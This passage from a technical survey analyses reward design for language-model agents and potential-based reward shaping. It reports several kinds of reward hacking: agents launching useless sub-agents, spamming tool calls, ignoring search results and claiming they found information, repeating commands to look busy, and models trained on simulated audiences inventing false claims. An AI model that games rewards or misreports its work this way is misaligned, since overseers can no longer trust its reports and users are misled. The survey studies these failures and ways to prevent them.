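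### How much evidence lies behind the known failures

Zhang's survey lists ways in which rewards for teamwork can go wrong. It says that researchers have reported all five of its reward-hacking failures and directly measured at least two, but doesn't say which two. Its list of orchestration failures mixes observed problems with expected ones. The table combines the two lists and adds evidence from other studies:

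| Failure | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious parallelism | An orchestrator launches useless sub-agents | Measured by Gandhi and colleagues under the count bonus |
| Lazy agent | One agent leaves the work to another | Measured in ReMA as a loss of influence |
| Padding | Messages grow to please a judge | Seen by Kenton and colleagues in early experiments |
| Tool spam | An agent makes redundant calls | Precaution: some designers reward calls only if they help the task |
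| Verifier collusion | A model and its judge drift together | Mostly argument, with tests that can detect the drift |
| Serial collapse | An orchestrator stops delegating | Precaution: Kimi K2.5's reward for launches |
| One dominant agent | Nearly all the work goes to one sub-agent | No measurement given |
| Copied summaries | Copying sub-agents' reports looks like progress | Precaution: one system adjusts rewards to filter it |
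| Change of team size | A policy meets a larger team than in training | Open question |

Kimi K2.5 rewards finished sub-tasks to guard against spurious parallelism. This precaution shows that its designers considered the failure likely enough to guard against, but it doesn't show how many useless sub-agents would appear without the reward. The experiment with the count bonus is stronger evidence because it changed the bonus and recorded the number of launches.

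Verifier collusion is easy to confuse with ordinary exploitation of a judge. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the judge came from the same model family, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable as the solver trained without a critic. But the judge was frozen, so only the solver changed. Measuring collusion would require a judge that also keeps learning.

Zhang also noticed that reported gains over baseline tend to be smaller for systems with many extra rewards than for systems with few, possibly because every extra reward gives the model something else to exploit. The systems used different tasks and baselines, however, so Zhang treats this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require training the same team on the same tasks and adding the rewards one at a time.

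## Paying agents for tool calls and for attention

Agents can also interact with tools, such as search engines, and with readers. Most of the evidence on tools comes from single agents, but the incentive is the same in a team. An agent can run another search as easily as send another message or launch another sub-agent, and it can collect a reward for the call without using the result. To earn attention, an agent has to learn what its readers react to.

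### Calls whose results don't matter

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources. The usual reward for such agents combines a correct answer with a correct format, which includes well-formed tool calls:

R = λR_format + (1 − λ)R_answer

The researchers define tool-call hacking as earning a high reward of this kind when the agent's reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools returned. They describe two recurring forms. The agent may settle into a narrow or repetitive pattern of calls, or it may ignore the results, so that replacing them with different ones changes neither its reasoning nor its answer. They limit the definition to search tools because a faulty calculation usually shows up in the answer, while an agent can guess an answer without reading the search results.

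To measure the first form, they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with the usual reward and three tools. One returned web addresses with short snippets, one read whole pages, and one looked up facts in a database. After training, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page. Ma and colleagues call these searches redundant, but the percentage alone doesn't prove it, since each search could have been a different, useful query. A more telling result is that the agent scored lower on five of seven question sets than the original version, which had only the first two tools.

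For the second form, the researchers replaced everything a tool returned with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then continued. The researchers say this happened consistently, but they show one example and give no rate.

The format reward doesn't grow with the number of calls, so it isn't a participation bonus in the strict sense. Ma and colleagues think the agent keeps calling whichever tool happens to bring reward early in training and stops using the others.

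### Rewarding use instead of calls

Their remedy makes the agent say after each call whether the result was helpful and, if it was, cite the numbered items it used. The reward is the average of three parts:

- The citation reward is 1 for a step with a valid, consistent statement and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps that follow a call.
- The sensitivity reward usually tests one step per attempt. If the agent said "helpful", a program swaps the cited evidence for unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. If the agent said "not helpful", the program inserts relevant-looking text and measures how far that probability rises.
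- The answer reward at first depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, it shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

If the probability of "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the evidence disappears, for example, the sensitivity reward is 0.6.

An agent can earn the citation reward with a useless call. It gets 0 for citations if it answers immediately, but 1 if it first runs a pointless search and correctly marks the result as unhelpful. Further pointless searches don't increase the reward because it is an average. Gandhi and colleagues' delegation bonus is also an average and has the same weakness.

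The new agent was more accurate than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points according to a judge model. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered its score less than the original DeepResearcher's. On a set of biomedical questions, the new agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The reward isn't the only difference in these comparisons, because the new agent first learned from examples written by GPT-5, while DeepResearcher started from scratch. But the examples can't explain the whole gain, since an agent trained only on them scored 45.5 on HotpotQA, one of the seven sets, compared with 67.2 after reinforcement learning.

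### Tool spam without a bonus

Agents can learn to make useless calls even when nothing rewards the calls themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent trained without rewards for efficiency. It sent far more queries than it needed, many of them almost identical, and its accuracy didn't improve.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that rewards based only on the final answer don't penalize needless tool calls when the answer is right. It adds a penalty for each call that a judge model labels unnecessary, such as a web search for a mathematics problem. Necessary calls earn no bonus, so the agent can't raise its reward by making more of them.

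Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained customer-service agents with simulated users and rewarded them only for completing the user's task. They wanted to stop agents from exploiting the syntax of tool calls and to leave them free to experiment. They also dropped the original tasks' requirement that agents tell the user certain facts, such as how many items were in stock, because it interfered with learning correct calls. This design doesn't reward tool calls themselves, but it doesn't discourage needless ones either.

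### Two incentives for using a visual tool

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested whether rewarding tool use improves accuracy. Their agent could zoom in on part of an image before answering a question about it. They trained it on 1,200 questions about where objects were in three-dimensional space. With the task reward alone, tool use fell from about 20% of attempts to about 2%, while accuracy rose.

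They then tried two incentives. The first was a fixed bonus for using the tool at least once, paid only if the answer was correct. The second, called a curiosity reward, didn't require a correct answer:

α·max(H − u, 0)

Here u is the share of attempts at a question that use the tool, and H is the target for u. The bonus shrinks as u rises and reaches zero at H. A penalty also applies to attempts that make too many calls.

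Both incentives drove tool use to about 100%, the curiosity reward within 20 training steps. Nothing in the curiosity reward's formula pushes tool use back down after it passes the target. Even a small fixed bonus can have a strong effect, because this form of group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every attempt at a question is correct, the bonus alone determines which attempts training reinforces.

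The gains in accuracy were marginal. The table gives the results for the fixed bonus, and the curiosity reward showed the same pattern:

| Training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy on spatial questions | Accuracy on a general depth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Task reward only | 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Task reward, tool banned | 0% | 58.1% | – |
| Fixed tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
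| Extra randomness | 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

The gain of 0.7 points on spatial questions is too small to mean much, given the automatic grader's error rate. When checked against people, the grader was wrong on 2.3% of the sampled answers from the agent trained on the task reward and 6.25% of those from the agent with the bonus.

The bonus made the agent zoom in about three times as often, but not on a wider range of places. The areas it chose overlapped about as much as they did without the bonus (0.557 and 0.554, where 1 means identical areas). Its written reasoning also became shorter and more repetitive.

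The last row of the table shows a better way to encourage exploration. Kim and colleagues added a term that favoured more random choices whenever the agent's behaviour became too predictable. The agent then looked at more varied areas and reached the highest accuracy, although it almost stopped using the tool by the end. The extra randomness didn't help when the tool was banned (57.8%), and using it for only the first 60 steps gave most of the benefit (62.5%). This suggests varied tool use early in training taught the agent something it could later apply without the tool.

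The methods ranked in the same order in a second experiment on medical images, which used a different agent and a larger set of tools. Accuracy was 46.3% with the task reward, 47.2% with a tool incentive and 48.8% with extra randomness. So a fall in tool use isn't always a problem that a designer needs to correct with a bonus.

### Repeating commands to look persistent

A reward for progress can turn into a reward for activity if the judge can't tell them apart. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained agents to fix software and work in a command-line terminal. Each agent planned its work in stages. It earned 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing, plus a smaller reward for each stage, based partly on a language model's judgment.

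If the task failed, a step scored −0.8 when the judge accepted its stage and −1.2 when it didn't. The stage reward applied only when either none of the attempts in a group succeeded or at least 75% did. In a group where every attempt failed, therefore, only the stage reward and a penalty the researchers had added as a guard distinguished one attempt from another.

Wang and colleagues designed the guard because they expected agents to exploit the judge. If a stage called for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, for instance, an agent could run the same test several times without changing anything. Simple checks therefore flagged steps such as these:

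- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running a command that does nothing, or only waits
- printing fixed text
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between

A flagged step scored −1 or less, even in a successful attempt where it could otherwise have scored 1.5. Steps that passed the checks earned nothing extra, so the checks couldn't become a new source of reward.

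The researchers then observed the problem when they removed the guard from a 30-step training run. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the level of the original model, while full training produced almost none. Compared with training with the guard, the agent made 18.7% more tool calls and solved 49.4% of software problems instead of 56.0%. Rerunning tests was a predicted trick, but the researchers report seeing agents print text and repeat commands that only read files or served as placeholders.

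Even without the guard, the agent solved more than the 44.0% it had solved before training, but empty repetition took away about half of the improvement.

### Training on simulated buyers, voters and readers

An invented detail may get an agent a better response from an audience than an accurate one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

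For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both messages and picked one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most of them preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments.

The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to look for deception. The table shows the results for text feedback. A share of 50% in the third column would mean that the audience had no preference:

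| Task | Model | Audience choices won by the trained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

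The most striking result is for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. In the sales task, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

Llama's social media posts gained readers and became less deceptive, so gaining readers doesn't always come with more deception. The paper's summary makes the link look stronger than it is by pairing a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the first figure comes from the simpler method and the second from text feedback.

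The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, education, income and similar facts instead of a biography. The trained models still won more often, and misleading sales claims and populist language still increased, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Qwen's sales pitches won 57.8% of choices with this audience, a much larger gain than before, but misleading claims rose by only 6%.

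In the one task where the researchers asked real people, they too preferred the trained model's writing, choosing Llama's new sales pitches over the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that real people would reward the same false claims. The simulated readers saw only the messages, so they couldn't check a death toll against the article. El and Zou suggest that real users might notice made-up claims and punish them.

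This experiment shows what a model can learn when its only reward is for winning over an audience. A participation bonus would be added to a task reward, and the task reward might limit deception.

### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, combined a reward for attention with other rewards and tested the result on real users. They worked on Meta's chatbot, whose users can mark a response with a heart, though only about 0.1% of responses get one. They trained a model to predict these hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

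They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. Responses also became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in conversations about role-play, relationships and companionship.

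The chatbot started saying goodbye because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one example, the version with the lower weight answered a greeting with a farewell. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, for instance to a user who was typing nonsense. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

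The reward for attention shortened conversations here, though one might expect it to prolong them. Han and colleagues mention other signals designers could choose, including whether the user continues the conversation. Rewarding that would favor follow-up questions over goodbyes and could lead agents to stall.

Average response length changed by 2% or less, possibly because the researchers had checked beforehand that their heart predictor didn't favor long responses.

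### Other rewards based on audience response

Designers often train a model to predict audience response because they can't show every draft to real people, and the agent may then exploit the predictor's mistakes. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the predictor was trained on the performance of past ads and picked the better of two new ads only about 57% of the time. Training reliably raised the predicted score, but after a certain point the ad text became irrelevant or repetitive.

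Training on audience response doesn't always increase repetition. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model trained on real-world responses to write social media posts. The share of its outputs with significant repetition fell from 28% to 17%, although the test had only six prompts.

More ambitious versions of these rewards are in development. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) rewards simulated social media users for posting, mentioning others, replying and getting positive feedback. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses records from 2.5 million users to build a simulator of likes, shares and comments, which supplies the training reward. In the first system, an agent could raise the posting part of its reward just by posting more. The second could have the same weakness as the ad predictor if the agent finds posts that the simulator overrates.

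### Agents that post without training on engagement

Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are very repetitive, which may be due to owners' instructions, deliberate spam or a language model stuck in a loop. The repetition can't show what agents learn from an engagement reward, because researchers have observed agents there without training them on the replies.

Estimates of the repetition depend on what each study counts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, including tens of thousands of requests for cryptocurrency. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 51.2% for comments alone, with one comment appearing 10,637 times. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) counts only cases where an agent repeats itself, and flags 14.3% of posts and 18.5% of comments. Over 40 days, *Form Without Function* (2026) flagged 10.0%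 of posts and 1.1% of comments as spam.

A few threads can distort such figures. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), spam accounts flooded only 0.8% of posts, but those posts held about half of all stored comments. If an agent rewarded for replies repeated itself on a site like this, that would be evidence against the reward only if the same agent had repeated itself less before training.

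## Calculating what a bonus pays for, and making repetition worthless

Needless messages, searches and repeated commands take up steps. If a bonus is simple enough, a designer can work out before training whether it makes those steps worthwhile. The door game shows how to do this, and how to design a bonus that agents can't increase by repeating an action.

### When stalling pays

Suppose the scout and the runner have already learned a code, so a single message tells the runner which door to open. If the scout sends k messages before the runner opens the door, the return is

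R = 0.1·(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏ = 2 − 0.95ᵏ

One message followed by the door gives a return of 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05, while nineteen messages followed by the door give about 1.62, the most the pair can earn.

| What the pair does | Task reward, discounted | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a random door at once | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sends one useful message, opens the right door | 0.95 | 1.05 |
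| Sends 20 messages, never opens a door | 0 | 1.28 |
| Sends 19 random messages, opens a random door | 0.09 | 1.34 |
| Sends 19 messages in the code, opens the right door | 0.38 | 1.62 |

A pair that sends 19 random messages and then guesses earns more than a pair that communicates perfectly and stops after one message.

To find the general rule, suppose the runner is ready to collect a prize P. Opening the door now returns P. Waiting for one more message returns λ + γP, where λ is the bonus per message. Delay therefore pays when

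λ > (1 − γ)P

With γ = 0.95 and a prize of 1, the threshold is 0.05, half the original bonus of 0.1. Whether the bonus exceeds the threshold doesn't depend on the step, so the pair does best either to stop after the first useful message or to wait until the last possible step. With a bonus of λ = 0.04, one message and the door give a return of 0.99, while nineteen messages and the door give only 0.88.

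The threshold is lower if the runner is likely to open the wrong door. A runner that can only guess gets 0.25 on average from opening a door, so delaying earns more whenever the bonus is above 0.0125. At λ = 0.04, an untrained pair would average 0.59 by sending 19 random messages and then guessing, but only 0.25 by guessing at once. A bonus too small to make a trained pair stall can therefore still teach an untrained pair to do so.

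The threshold also falls as the discount factor rises, from 0.01 at γ = 0.99 to zero at γ = 1. Language-model training often uses no discount. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, derives GRPO with γ = 1 and a reward only at the end of the attempt. In that setting, any positive bonus per message makes it worthwhile to use every step the designer allows, unless each step also carries a penalty.

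Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) described an early case of this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

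### Rewarding a change of state

The circling stops being profitable if riding away costs as much as riding back earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method and traced some well-known failures of extra rewards to designs that don't follow it. The method is called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

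F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. For the bicycle, Φ could measure closeness to the goal.

These payments cancel over an episode. If the agents pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agents arrive in the state and a minus sign when they leave it. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agents can't change that amount, because it depends only on where they started.

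In the door game, let Φ be 0.1 once the runner knows which door to open, and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. Suppose the scout sends one useful message and repeats it twice, and then the runner opens the door:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Payment | Payment, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful message | 0 | 0.1 | +0.095 | +0.0950 |
| Repeat | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.0048 |
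| Repeat | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.0045 |
| Door opens | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.0857 |

The discounted bonuses add up to zero regardless of the number of repeats. The useful message adds 0.095, each idle step subtracts 0.005, and opening the door subtracts 0.1. Only the task reward is left, which is 0.95 after one message and 0.38 after nineteen, so the pair no longer gains by stalling.

### Choosing the potential

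The designer still needs a way to tell whether the runner knows the right door. One option is to set Φ to 0.1 times the probability that the runner assigns to that door. This potential changes during training, because the runner learns more from the same symbol as the code develops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that earlier work allows potentials to change under fairly mild conditions. But a potential based on knowledge can't help the pair start a code, because no message raises Φ until some symbol has a meaning. The joint exploration problem therefore remains.

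The speaking reward that Sarkar and colleagues used in their version of Among Us looks similar because it is based on changes in the crew's belief. However, they didn't take the reward back at the end, and they rewarded each speaker only for changes that followed its own messages. If another player lowers the crew's belief in the right answer, a speaker can earn the reward again by restoring it.

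A pretrained model can also supply the potential. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams in a football simulator. They turned each state of the match into an image and used a vision-language model to score how well the image matched a sentence describing, for instance, cooperative attacking play. They used this score as the potential and set it to zero at the end of the episode. Players can't accumulate reward by moving in and out of a formation that looks cooperative, because leaving it takes away the reward they got for entering it, apart from the effect of the discount.

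Lu and colleagues point out that an ideal potential would be the return the agents can expect from each state when they play an equilibrium. In the door game's best equilibrium, this is 0.95 before the useful message and 1 after it. The average payment for each action, including the prize, is then:

- sending the useful message: 0.95 × 1 − 0.95 = 0
- sending an empty message first: 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.0475
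- guessing without a message: 0.25 − 0.95 = −0.70
- repeating the useful message: 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05
- opening the right door after the useful message: 1 − 1 = 0

Each mistake immediately brings a penalty equal to the long-run reward it loses, so the agents don't have to look ahead. But calculating this potential exactly requires solving the game, so in practice Φ has to be an approximation.

### Why a flat payment doesn't fit

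A flat bonus of 0.1 per message can't be written as potential-based shaping. Opening a door earns no bonus and leads to a terminal state, which has a potential of 0. The formula therefore requires 0 = γ·0 − Φ(s), so Φ must be 0 in every state where the runner could open a door. The bonus for a message that leads from one such state to another would then have to be γ·0 − 0 = 0, not 0.1.

A designer can still base a potential on the number of messages. If Φ is 0.1 times the number sent so far, the first message earns 0.095, the second 0.09 and the nineteenth 0.005. Opening the door after 19 messages then brings a penalty of 1.9, which cancels all the earlier bonuses once discounting is included. Unlike the potential based on knowledge, this one rewards messages from the start of training, so a learning agent has an early reason to try the channel, without a long conversation being worth more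 than a short one.

### The guarantee for several agents

Ng and colleagues proved their result for a single agent. With several agents, the question is whether the extra payments change the Nash equilibria. Lu and colleagues proved the following for any stochastic game with a discount factor. Each player i may have its own potential Φᵢ, as long as it is zero in every terminal state:

- If every player's extra reward is potential-based, the game with the extra rewards has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original.
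- If the extra rewards are not potential-based, there are games in which they change the equilibria.

The cancellation gives a short proof of the first part. If the other players' policies are fixed, the payments change player i's expected return from state s onwards by −Φᵢ(s), whatever player i does. This change is the same for every policy, so a policy that was at least as good as every alternative before still is. The argument also works in reverse, so shaping neither adds nor removes an equilibrium. Lu and colleagues apply it to individual actions. They subtract Φᵢ(s) from each action's equilibrium value and show that the results satisfy the equations of the game with shaping.

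For the second part, they construct a game with three states in which only player 1's choice matters. From state 1, the player can go directly to state 3, where nothing more happens, or take a detour through state 2. Let Δ be the extra reward that the detour earns compared with the direct route:

Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3)

With potential-based shaping, Δ is always zero. If Δ is positive with another kind of bonus, suppose the direct route earns a task reward of Δ/2 and the detour earns none. The player should take the direct route, but the bonus makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the same construction makes the player wrongly avoid the detour.

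The door game is an example. Once the runner knows which door to open, the direct route is to open it and the detour is to wait for one more message. The flat bonus makes Δ = 0.1. Without the bonus, opening the door now is worth 1 and opening it a step later is worth 0.95, so the direct route is better by 0.05, which is Δ/2. With the bonus, waiting is better by 0.05.

Despite the second part, a bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular game. A flat bonus of 0.04 isn't potential-based, but a pair that knows the code still does best to open the door promptly. Without the guarantee, the designer has to check each game separately, which is much harder in most games than in this one.

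The guarantee also preserves bad equilibria, such as random messages with immediate random guesses in the door game and mutual defection in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) independently proved the first part in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that it also holds when agents see only part of the state, if the potential depends on what the agents observe.

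### The final potential must be zero

Lu and colleagues required a final potential of zero but didn't explain why. Grześ showed that without this requirement, the bonuses add γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the agents can influence the first term by choosing where and when the episode ends.

In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, these states are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

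The mistake is easy to make with a count of the scout's messages, because the count doesn't change when a door opens. If the designer leaves the final potential at 0.1 times the count, a pair that sends k messages gets a reward of 0.95ᵏ × (1 + 0.095k). This is 1.04 for one message and reaches a maximum of 1.17 at nine, so stalling again increases the pair's reward.

Using the same non-zero potential for every final state is safe only without a discount. With a discount, a constant potential C adds γᴺC to the return, an amount that depends on how long the episode lasted. Cancelling the last bonus, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, doesn't work either, because the states just before the end can have different potentials and the difference stays in the agent's return.

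The error can also create an equilibrium. Grześ used a game by Boutilier in which two agents each choose between actions a and b. On the first step, agent 1's choice alone determines whether they enter a safe branch, where both earn 9, or a risky one. On the risky branch, both earn 10 if they choose the same action on the second step and lose 10 otherwise.

Failing to coordinate isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 could have chosen the safe branch. But suppose the episode ends after two steps and the designer assigns a potential of M to the state after a failure. Without a discount, failing then earns M − 10. If M is more than 20, this exceeds the payoffs of 10 and 9, so neither agent has a reason to change its action.

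A final state is any state in which the episode stops, including one reached when time runs out. In the door game, the potential has to drop to zero after step 20 even if the runner never opens a door. It also has to drop to zero when a language-model attempt reaches its token limit. If another attempt passes through the same state and continues, the state can keep its ordinary potential in that attempt.

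### The two discounts must match

The bonuses also cancel only if they use the same γ the agents learn with. Suppose the door game's designer leaves γ out and sets the bonus to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agents still discount by 0.95. The useful message then earns 0.1, idle steps carry no penalty, and opening the door carries a penalty of 0.1. Because the agents discount later penalties, the pair gains by delaying this one.

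The mistake is harmless in this case. The return from k messages is Φ + (1 − Φ)·0.95ᵏ, where Φ is the potential once the runner knows the door. With Φ = 0.1, the return falls with every extra message, and it would rise only if Φ were larger than the prize.

In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated factory with a discount of 1.0 in the payments and 0.95 in most of the learning. They used 1.0 for both in one experiment and concluded that the mismatch had made little practical difference. This is weak evidence, because that experiment also used a different scenario. They also used changes in potential as the whole reward instead of adding them to a task reward. If such payments cancelled exactly, every policy would earn the same total and the agents would have nothing to learn from.

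### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but it can change which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko explain this with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards

r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose all the estimates in the door game start at zero. After the first success without shaping, only the estimate for opening the door rises. The estimate for the useful message rises in a later episode, when the next state already has a higher value. With shaping, it rises immediately.

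Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping has the same effect on behaviour as adding the potential Φ(s) to every initial estimate for state s. This holds for agents that choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. A single agent with poor initial estimates takes longer to find the best policy, but under the usual conditions it still finds it. When several agents learn together, each agent's early choices affect what the others experience, so poor initial estimates can lead the whole group to a worse equilibrium.

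They tested this in Boutilier's game, with 100 runs of 100,000 episodes for each set-up. The good potential was higher after successful coordination, and the bad potential was higher after a failure:

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Good potential | The best equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Bad potential | The safe equilibrium, never the best one |
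| Flat payments that favored failure | Failing to coordinate |

The last row shows what the guarantee prevents. Devlin and Kudenko gave these agents a bonus of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for failing there. Failure then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, and successful coordination earned 10 + 10 = 20. The bad potential also favored failure, but the agents that received it never settled on failing because it was still not an equilibrium. Those agents ended up with 9 instead of 10.

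Shaping also affected how fast agents learned. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were already more likely to play the best equilibrium than agents without shaping ever became. Agents with the bad potential settled on the safe equilibrium after 10,000 episodes, while agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle. Fast convergence is therefore not evidence that a potential is good.

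### No effect when only totals count

Potential-based shaping has no effect if training compares attempts only by their total reward. GRPO compares them this way even when agents earn rewards on separate turns, because it first adds up each attempt's rewards, as *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) explains.

Without a discount, the shaping rewards in an attempt add up to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final potential is zero, this sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt at a prompt because they all start from the same state. Shaping then shifts each attempt's total reward and the group's mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages don't change.

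Calculating a bonus with a different discount from the one used in training can make things worse. Suppose the designer of the door game calculates the bonuses with γ = 0.95, but training adds them up without a discount. A useful message adds 0.095 to the total reward and opening the door then subtracts 0.1, for a net loss of 0.005. Now suppose all eight attempts in a group find the prize, four after a useful message and four by a lucky guess. The attempts with a message total 0.995 and the guesses total 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of −1 for the attempts with a message and +1 for the guesses, so training would discourage useful messages.

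Shaping can make a difference only if training assigns credit step by step, and even then it may not. *TAPO* (2026) describes a method called GiGPO, which compares steps from different attempts that have the same observation. If the comparison uses all the reward that follows each step, shaping still cancels, because the shaping rewards from state s onwards always add up to −Φ(s). Shaping would matter if steps with the same observation came from states with different potentials, or if the algorithm replaced the later rewards with a learned estimate, as Q-learning does.

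For a designer using ordinary GRPO, capping the number of messages that earn the bonus or annealing the bonus weight is easier than building a potential function, and does affect training.

### Learning a reward from rankings

Designing a good potential requires knowledge of the task. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead has a network learn a reward during training, alternating between two phases. In the first, the agents play and learn only from the network's rewards, which replace the task reward. In the second, the network trains on pairs of short segments of play, learning to give a higher total reward to whichever segment earned more task reward.

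Abboud and Gal's guarantee depends on two reward functions being equivalent, meaning that they put every possible sequence of play in the same order. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent has the same best policies under equivalent rewards. If this is true for every agent and every choice of the others' policies, the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

The door game's flat bonus breaks this condition. A win after one message gets a higher task reward (0.95) than a win after nineteen (0.38), but adding the bonus reverses this order. Potential-based shaping keeps the order because it changes the return of every episode from the same start by the same amount.

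The guarantee has two demanding assumptions. The first is that nothing in the game happens by chance, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose an agent can choose a sure 0.4 or an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5 on average. Raising the 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the sure option better. The door game doesn't meet this assumption, since a runner without a message has to gamble. Potential-based shaping doesn't need this assumption. The second assumption is that the learned ranking is exactly right. In practice, the network only approximates the correct ranking, and it sees one agent's local observation and action at a time.

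The researchers tested ARMS on a 20 × 20 grid in which 30% of the cells were obstacles. Each agent had to reach a goal without colliding with others, and then received a new goal. It earned 0.01 whenever it stepped onto a waypoint on its planned route, but the reward arrived only as a lump sum every 20 steps in most experiments. For comparison, they trained agents without extra reward and agents with a potential based on the distance to the goal. The table shows the total waypoint reward at the end of training, averaged over ten runs, for agents that each learned independently:

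| Agents | Steps between rewards | No extra reward | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had no advantage when the agents received their reward at every step. The distance potential was also crude because it ignored walls, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a better potential would perform.

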